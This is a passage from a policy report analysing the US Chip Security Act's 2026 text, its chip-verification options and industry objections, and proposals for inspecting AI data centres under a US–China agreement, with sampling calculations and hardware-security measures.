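The White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. A year earlier, it and Nvidia got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. A veto looks unlikely this time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump wants the military funding and will have to sign almost anything that comes with it.

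### How the wording changed

The best guide until Congress publishes the final text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a full version of the bill that he offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill. The negotiators may have worked from a different version, so some details could change.

Two other documents show how the bill developed. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, has the old and new wording side by side. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March.

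| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports of possible diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further measures | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Making those measures compulsory | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

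The June text would let Commerce decide whether to adopt the reporting duty, but it makes the trigger stricter for exporters. The July 2025 draft would have required a licensed exporter to report "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed users or undergone tampering. Under the June text, the exporter would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. If server 467 stopped answering pings for no known reason, the exporter would have had nothing to report under the July draft. Under the June text, it would have to report the silence after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault.

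The June text covers fewer locations than the July draft, which made a chip reportable if it was anywhere other than the location in the licence application. In the June text, verification concerns only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. A server moved from its approved hall in Malaysia to a warehouse in Thailand could be on its way to China. The move might break other export rules, but it would not count as diversion under the June text unless Commerce had named Thailand.

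### Audits, company statements, pings and everything else

The June text requires each chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that enables "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The definition gives four options.

Option (A) is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. The text does not specify who does them, how often, how many servers must be checked, or whether the auditor must open a case or query a chip. A contractor scanning labels once a year would arguably count as an inventory. An operator could pass it with dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case, or with genuine servers that it moves elsewhere the next day. Commerce could reject such a check as unreliable verification, but it would have to say so in its regulations.

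A more thorough audit need not cost much. Suppose one inspector can query 20 servers a day over a cable. The inspector would need 13 days to check 260 servers in the example hall, enough for a 95 per cent chance of noticing if ten of the hall's servers were missing. The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would fill 12.5 such halls. Auditing them all four times a year would take 650 inspector-days, or about three full-time inspectors, plus travel. The cost would rise if the chips were spread over many small sites, but it would still be tiny compared with the price of the hardware.

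The government does not seem to plan to do this work itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed duties do not include inspections, so exporters or their contractors would presumably do the audits. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case shows the risk of that arrangement.

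Option (B) is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. It can come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. The text calls this an attestation, though it is a company's statement rather than a signed reply from a chip. Commerce must also determine that the US company "verifiably certifies" its continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal is useful because both are legitimate reasons for parts to leave the building.

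This option suits a large US cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad and has a lot to lose from a false statement. It offers little protection against a dishonest company, because the operator is vouching for its own custody. An honest company may also be wrong because an employee has lied to it. A US headquarters does not rule this out, since two of the Super Micro defendants worked for a US company. However, Super Micro could not have used this option for the servers it sold to Company-1, because it no longer controlled them. The control condition mentions only US companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign entity would have to prove.

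Option (C) is a location ping from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware. An operator could copy a key to deceive the check, but it would be easier to switch off or move its servers and leave the pings unanswered. This option is therefore useful only if someone has to explain unanswered pings. Without a duty to report them, Commerce might never learn of them.

Option (D) covers other mechanisms, or combinations of mechanisms, that Commerce determines can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. The July 2025 draft required these mechanisms to achieve "geolocation verification". Option (D)'s broader wording would let Commerce accept evidence other than location measurements, such as an unbroken seal on a storeroom.

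A dishonest operator would find pings combined with audits that open the case the hardest to defeat. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a statement from an established US cloud company but require both pings and audits from a new company in a country with a smuggling problem.

### Where tags, door sensors and access logs could count

The June text's definition includes any "physical security mechanism", though it does not name asset tags, seals, cameras, door sensors or access logs. Commerce could approve a system of seals and door sensors under option (D), and tags could speed up an inventory under option (A).

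Access logs would be most useful under option (B). A company can hardly demonstrate continuous control of 1,000 servers without recording who opened the racks and what left the building. But the text does not require the company to send copies or hashes of these logs to anyone, so the company could edit them before an investigation.

Commerce could demand some of the records later. The bill would let it keep a register of chips, with their locations and current users, and require information for the register from anyone involved in the chips' sale, distribution or "physical security". That last group probably includes the data centre's guards and the company that runs its door system. Rehman objects that the register is optional and argues that its records would also help to verify a future treaty. The register would also provide a baseline inventory from a source outside the hall, although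 only for exported chips.

The requirement applies to the export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of a chip. Chips already abroad would therefore seem to be covered only if they moved, changed hands, or were put to a use different enough for BIS to treat the change as a transfer. An operator with undeclared servers in a warehouse would have no reason to do any of this openly.

### Periodic does not mean unannounced

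Rehman's main criticism is that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Otherwise, operators can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound.

Audits can be unannounced and still be "periodic" in the ordinary sense, for example if an auditor visits four times a year on dates that nobody else knows. But a company could also argue that an appointment on the first Monday of each quarter meets the requirement. Commerce could settle this by setting a minimum number of visits and a maximum notice period, such as 24 hours, and by letting the auditor choose which servers to open.

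Unannounced visits also require a right of entry, which the bill cannot give US officials in a country such as Malaysia. An exporter could use the sales contract to give a private auditor that right, but the contract would also have to bind anyone who later buys or stores the servers.

BIS used to secure access in advance through its Data Center Validated End-User programme, introduced in October 2024. A foreign data centre could apply for approval and then receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. It had to describe its physical and computer security and its customers, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The reviews let officials check what the operator had reported about itself, and an operator who refused a visit risked losing a valuable approval.

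BIS removed the programme in November 2026, and the June text does not revive it. However, the text would have Commerce recommend whether countries could receive chips on easier terms if the chips have security mechanisms. Easier terms could again give operators a reason to accept inspections.

### What Commerce would decide, and by when

If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, Commerce will have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms and their costs in July 2027. Proposed regulations would follow in September and a final rule in December. The study of further measures would be due in December 2028, with annual updates for three years. Commerce would have up to two years after completing a study to make any of those measures compulsory, which could mean December 2030. Rehman considers this schedule far too slow but notes that Commerce could act before these deadlines.

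The requirement for mechanisms applies only "to the extent consistent with" the first report's recommendations. If Commerce recommended nothing stricter than annual audits, exporters would probably not have to do much more. The first mechanisms must also use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. That would probably exclude GPU fingerprinting, which researchers have tried on only 24 chips.

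The later study must cover ways to prevent tampering, including what it would cost an attacker to defeat each method on a large scale. These estimates would be valuable because there is little public evidence on how hard it would be to deceive location checks for thousands of chips at once. The original May 2025 bill also listed two subjects for study that the July 2025 draft removed: verifying what chips compute, and changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

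Commerce could also waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its other powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. The conditions are demanding, but Commerce itself would decide whether they are met.

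### Feasibility, backdoors and lost sales

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues for the bill in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) on the grounds that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund also makes an argument aimed at the industry in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the 2025 version of the bill. It argues that a government that cannot track chips must either block sales to countries with a smuggling risk or accept the smuggling, and that verification would let it approve more sales to trusted partners. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, enough to fill the example hall more than 17 times.

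This argument is plausible, but it depends on Washington relaxing its controls in return. The June text contains only a request for recommendations on doing so. The verification would also have to be good enough to justify the extra sales, and an annual label count would not be.

Opponents expect the bill to drive customers away. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a politician who voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as munitions, argues that the satellite rules encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. It warns that chip buyers could similarly turn to Huawei, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The comparison fits a ban on sales better than a requirement to check where chips are. Huawei's sales in China are also weak evidence about buyers in Malaysia,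 since Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China. Still, some buyers may well prefer a slower chip that does not report to an American company.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. That cannot describe audits and inventories, which companies have long known how to do, but it is a more reasonable description of pings, which nobody had publicly tested against determined smugglers across thousands of chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry's demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" is circular, because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide it. A staged introduction would answer both sides, and the bill allows one because its requirements can vary by region and company.

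Nvidia's statements make the feasibility objection hard to sustain. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives went further in private technical discussions, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account alone would be modest evidence, because he sponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But about two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at non-US neoclouds, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the software could not work. Neither the announcement nor Foster's account establishes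 that the software would still work if an operator tried to falsify its results.

CBO's estimate leaves out what Nvidia and its customers would pay for pings and audits, so it does not settle the dispute about costs. CBO omits these costs because exporters already need licences for these chips, and it does not count new licence conditions as mandates.

Nvidia's other public objection is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill forbids such features. This overstates the text, which says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware. It does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them under another law. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but both the July 2025 draft and the June text would let Commerce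 verify locations itself and keep the register.

Nvidia's concern about stricter legislation to come also has some basis. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under that bill, advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and a chip could not connect until someone had verified it.

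## Proposals for inspecting data centres under an international agreement

Only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could give American inspectors the right to enter a data centre in China, because the Chip Security Act could not grant it. China would presumably want the same right in return. Under such an agreement, the operator may be a state, which controls the customs office and the power company as well as the building. The verifier may be a rival state or an international body.

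Scher and Thiergart wrote their report on verification mechanisms with such an agreement between the United States and China in mind. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, examined a wider range of agreements and reached similar conclusions about physical inspection. Scher also co-wrote that report, so the similar conclusions are not independent confirmation.

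### Building the first inventory

Scher and Thiergart's wider proposals add evidence from the factories to the low-tech scheme of declarations and sample checks described earlier. Put together, the baseline inventory would need roughly these steps:

1. Each state declares its data centres with AI chips and lists the chips in each.
2. Owners register every chip and its location, and update the register when they sell one.
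3. Chipmakers document where each new chip goes after it leaves the factory.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and authenticate a random sample.
5. Intelligence agencies look for sites missing from the declarations.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres. More than 80 per cent of the electricity used in data centres goes to other kinds of computing, so inspectors who visited every large site would find no AI chips at most of them. They would also have to ask for access to government networks unrelated to the agreement. Hidden AI sites can also be fairly small. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and 20 such clusters in different places might together be able to train a large model.

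An accurate production figure limits how much hardware can be hidden. Suppose factories have made one million accelerators, inspectors can account for 950,000, and receipts show that recyclers destroyed another 20,000. That leaves at most 30,000 unexplained, enough for almost four example halls. Harack and colleagues consider a perfect system that covers only 80 per cent of a state's hardware, and say that how much this should worry a verifier depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the state had one million accelerators, the other 20 per cent would fill 40 clusters of 5,000, which would be hard to accept in an agreement that limits large training runs.

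The inventory also needs identifiers that a state cannot forge. Scher and Thiergart consider ordinary serial numbers too weak and suggest a secret key in the chip or a physical feature that nobody can copy. If inspectors update the register only on rare visits, Harack and colleagues think it might be enough to glue glitter to the hardware and photograph it. The glitter's random pattern serves the same purpose as the cut fibres in a COBRA seal.

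Harack and colleagues say physically inspecting all the world's AI chips would be an enormous undertaking, and they consider frequent full inspections infeasible. They propose that inspectors check a site's hardware at the start, recheck small parts of it after repairs or when the verifier is suspicious, and make random visits. They think a reasonable number of inspectors could manage this, citing calculations by Yonadav Shavit.

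A rough estimate supports these proposals. At the earlier rate of 20 servers per inspector per day, checking one million accelerators in 125,000 servers would take 6,250 working days, or about 28 inspectors for a year. Harack and colleagues cite a count of 3.76 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, and checking those would take about 107 inspectors for a year. Travel and checks of the building and its network equipment would add to this, perhaps a great deal, but two governments that wanted an agreement could still afford it.

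### How many servers to check

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 servers in the example hall are missing or fake, and the inspector picks servers at random without checking any of them twice. The chance that the first is genuine is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. After 57 checks, the chance of having found nothing wrong is:

(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (894 ÷ 944) ≈ 0.049

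The inspector therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. This calculation uses the hypergeometric formula, which applies to sampling without replacement. For the earlier case of ten missing servers, the formula gives 258 checks.

Both results assume that the inspector recognises every fake. Let *d* be the chance that a check on a fake server exposes it. An empty slot has a *d* of 1, because anyone can see that the server is gone. For a good replica, *d* depends on what the inspector does:

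| Chance *d* that a check exposes a fake | Checks needed if 50 are fake | Checks needed if 10 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 258 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 517 |
| 0.1 | 581 | Not possible; checking all 1,000 gives 65% |
| 0 | Not possible | Not possible |

The last row applies when every fake carries a genuine label and the inspector only reads labels. Opening the case or querying the accelerators raises *d*, which helps far more than scanning a few hundred more labels.

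The table also assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. A state would probably make all its fakes in the same way, so if the inspector's test misses one, it may miss them all. Inspectors can reduce this risk by varying the test, for example opening some servers and running a demanding calculation on others. They should also draw the sample only after the state has handed over its list, and reach each chosen server quickly, before the operator can bring in a genuine one from another hall.

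Sampling across a whole country takes few checks if the loss is large. If 5 per cent of 125,000 servers are missing, 59 checks are enough, only two more than in the example hall. If a state has removed 5,000 accelerators, or 625 servers, the inspectors need about 600 checks. That is 30 days' work at 20 servers a day, but a random sample would include servers in nearly all of the 125 halls, so most of the effort would go into travel and getting access.

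### Cameras, exits and return visits

Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras in data centres. The inspectors would use them to watch the chips and their connections and see if someone removed, added or modified anything.

Inspectors would also monitor the exits, a method with a precedent in arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed a very similar one, so American inspectors needed equipment to distinguish between the two as they left a factory. Harack and colleagues point out that work on this equipment had started years before the treaty was signed. A data centre's loading dock could have a similar checkpoint, but because accelerators are much smaller than missiles, guards would have to search bags and rubbish bins as well as lorries.

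Harack and colleagues propose adding infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, which measure movement. Several independent systems are harder to deceive than one, and these sensors can detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute. Challenge inspections, which the verifier can request if it suspects a particular site, need limits because a state could request a visit just to look around a rival's military base.

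### Using cables to limit training

Cameras and inspections might also restrict what the counted chips can do, without anyone reading the operator's code. Training a large model on thousands of accelerators requires them to exchange a huge amount of data. Inference (running a finished model) needs much less communication between groups of accelerators. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods, each with fast internal connections but only a very slow connection to the rest.

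They illustrate this with pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. Conventional training would send about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction between a pod and the others. Inference would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They assume that better methods could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, but a limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still make training about 100 times slower.

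The example hall would have 62 such pods of 16 servers each, with eight left over. At the limited speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need a physical switch that allowed full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras could show the switch's position. The pods might also need metal cages to block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter about as fast as a 5G phone could bypass the limit.

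The figures are illustrative, and changes in how companies train models could make the method less useful. If most of the computing is used to generate examples for a model to learn from, each pod can do that part separately. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this problem, and Harack and colleagues note that reasoning models have already made inference more important.

### Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

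A stronger option than watching servers with cameras is to put the accelerators in an enclosure that detects when someone opens or drills into it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, mentioned earlier for its location checks, is one of the proposals known as flexHEG. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of flexHEG in which a box around a chip or a whole server also contains a small secure processor. Inspectors could fit this box to existing hardware if they had temporary access.

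The inspector would authenticate the accelerators and close the box. The processor would then send signed messages confirming that the box was intact, and could also record or restrict what the accelerators did. If a sensor detected tampering, a tamper-evident design would report it or leave a lasting trace, while a tamper-proof design would also disable or destroy the accelerators.

Harack and colleagues see a big advantage in building the protection into an enclosure around the chip instead of into the chip itself. Nobody can check every transistor in a modern accelerator without destroying it, and a state may fear that a foreign manufacturer has hidden something inside. With an enclosure, both sides need to trust only the simpler hardware around the accelerator. Older accelerators that lack suitable security features can also be used under the agreement.

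The enclosure still has to resist tampering by a state, which Harack and colleagues consider very difficult. A server that draws 14 kilowatts also needs a lot of cooling air or liquid, so the enclosure cannot be completely closed. Self-destruction makes false alarms expensive. If false alarms destroyed 1 per cent of the example hall's servers each year, the operator would lose ten servers, worth about $2.8 million at the price in the Greg Lui case. Operators would probably prefer an enclosure that only reports tampering, but then someone must be able to respond to the report.

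### Cameras and locks that outsiders can verify

A data centre today may have cameras, electronic locks and chips that can produce signed attestations, but an outsider usually cannot check them all together. In a short conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining them. Outside parties could view tamper-evident cameras and verify the access controls, while the computing equipment would attest to its identity and configuration.

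Inspectors could verify custody by comparing records from the locks, cameras and accelerators. If the lock signed a record that rack 117 had opened at 02:14, an outside inspector could look at signed footage from the same minute and then query the rack's accelerators. A signature would not prove that the footage showed the real rack, since someone could put a photograph of a full rack in front of the lens. Inspectors would therefore have to check the cameras as well as the servers.

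According to Aarne, processors, accelerators and network chips can already attest to their identity and security updates. Confidential computing, which keeps data hidden inside a protected part of a chip, can also show an outsider what code runs there. But somebody still has to develop the physical security technology and the methods for linking all the records, and agree on standards. Without precise standards, governments cannot require such a system or put it in a treaty.

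Aarne also says data centres have a commercial reason to build the equipment, because customers and regulators would trust them more. The equipment could therefore come into use before any treaty exists. However, a customer worried about thieves may accept much weaker protection than a rival government would, so a commercial product might need substantial changes for use under a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible many of these measures are and how long they would take:

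| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year | Find and list existing chips |
| Monitored perimeter and exits | High | Under 2 years | Give both sides access to the monitoring |
| Chip identity that is hard to forge | High | 1–3 years | Test keys against attacks by states, or make new chips |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years | Adapt seals, packaging and cameras to AI hardware |
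| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years | Build packaging that disables the chip |
| Full flexHEG system | Medium | 2–5 years | Develop an enclosure and processor that both sides trust |

These estimates assume strong political will, so they count from when governments commit money and people, not from the report's publication. Governments could begin simple inspections immediately if they granted access. Trustworthy remote evidence would take longer, which is a good reason to develop the equipment before negotiations start.

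### Secret sites, spying and repairs

States may not want a rival to know where their military chips are. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers could use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. Harack and colleagues reply that an inspector walking through an AI data centre would mainly see its layout, hardware and cables, which the inspector is there to check anyway. Like Scher and Thiergart, they also advise governments not to put AI servers next to secret military equipment, which is easier to avoid in a new building than in an existing one.

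Harack and colleagues suggest using data centres in shipping containers for hardware whose location must stay secret. Both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility and close it. The operator could then take it anywhere, while instruments inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the operator would have to bring the container back.

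A verifier might still be able to find the container by setting off electromagnetic pulses or minor earthquakes in a few places and seeing exactly when the container's sensors reacted to each. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

The monitoring equipment could also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when confidential computing protects it. They think total power use over longer periods would be safe to share. A hidden transmitter in a camera is harder to rule out. The two sides could build the cameras together from simple, older chips and destroy a random few to examine them. This would probably reveal transmitters if many cameras contained them, but it could miss a single one, which might be enough for spying.

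Supervising repairs could require more inspectors than the first inventory. Harack and colleagues say that an inspector might have to watch whenever someone works on the chips, and they want further research on how much this would slow operations. At the failure rates IBM reports, the example hall would have 20 to 50 failed servers a month. One resident inspector could watch those repairs if the operator scheduled them. One million accelerators would fill 125 such halls and need 125 inspectors every year, whereas querying every server once would take 28 inspectors one year. Covering night shifts would take several times as many inspectors.

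The operator could instead leave broken hardware in place, as Harack and colleagues suggest for the containers. They expect a moderate cost, which may be optimistic. At IBM's failure rates, 22 to 46 per cent of the servers would fail within a year. Some of those would still have several working accelerators, but the state would need a lot of spare capacity or regular trips back to the inspection facility.

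### Hidden factories and old chips

Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would miss chips from a secret factory. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could prevent secret production for years by monitoring chip factories and the machines they depend on. Harack and colleagues note that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. This is a strong argument as long as useful accelerators require those machines. A state that could make enough accelerators with older equipment, or build its own lithography machines, would be much harder to monitor.

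The two reports disagree somewhat about human sources. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Harack and colleagues think they are severely limited when the stakes are high, because a state can employ only people it trusts and keep witnesses away from inspectors. Intelligence agencies may learn about a factory anyway, but revealing what they know could expose their source. A challenge inspection lets a government act without explaining its suspicion, although choosing the right building still gives the other side some information.

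For untracked chips made before the agreement, Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring resales and offering small owners tax incentives or other help to move their chips into large data centres. Harack and colleagues mention the option of starting with the newest chips and adding older ones later. That would cover the most powerful hardware first, and unregistered chips would become a smaller share of the total as factories made more.

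However, old chips can become more useful over time as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors enforcing an agreement meant to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability would therefore have to keep looking for old chips long after companies had stopped wanting them. If the aim was only to stop one side from getting far ahead of the other, inspectors could probably ignore most old chips.
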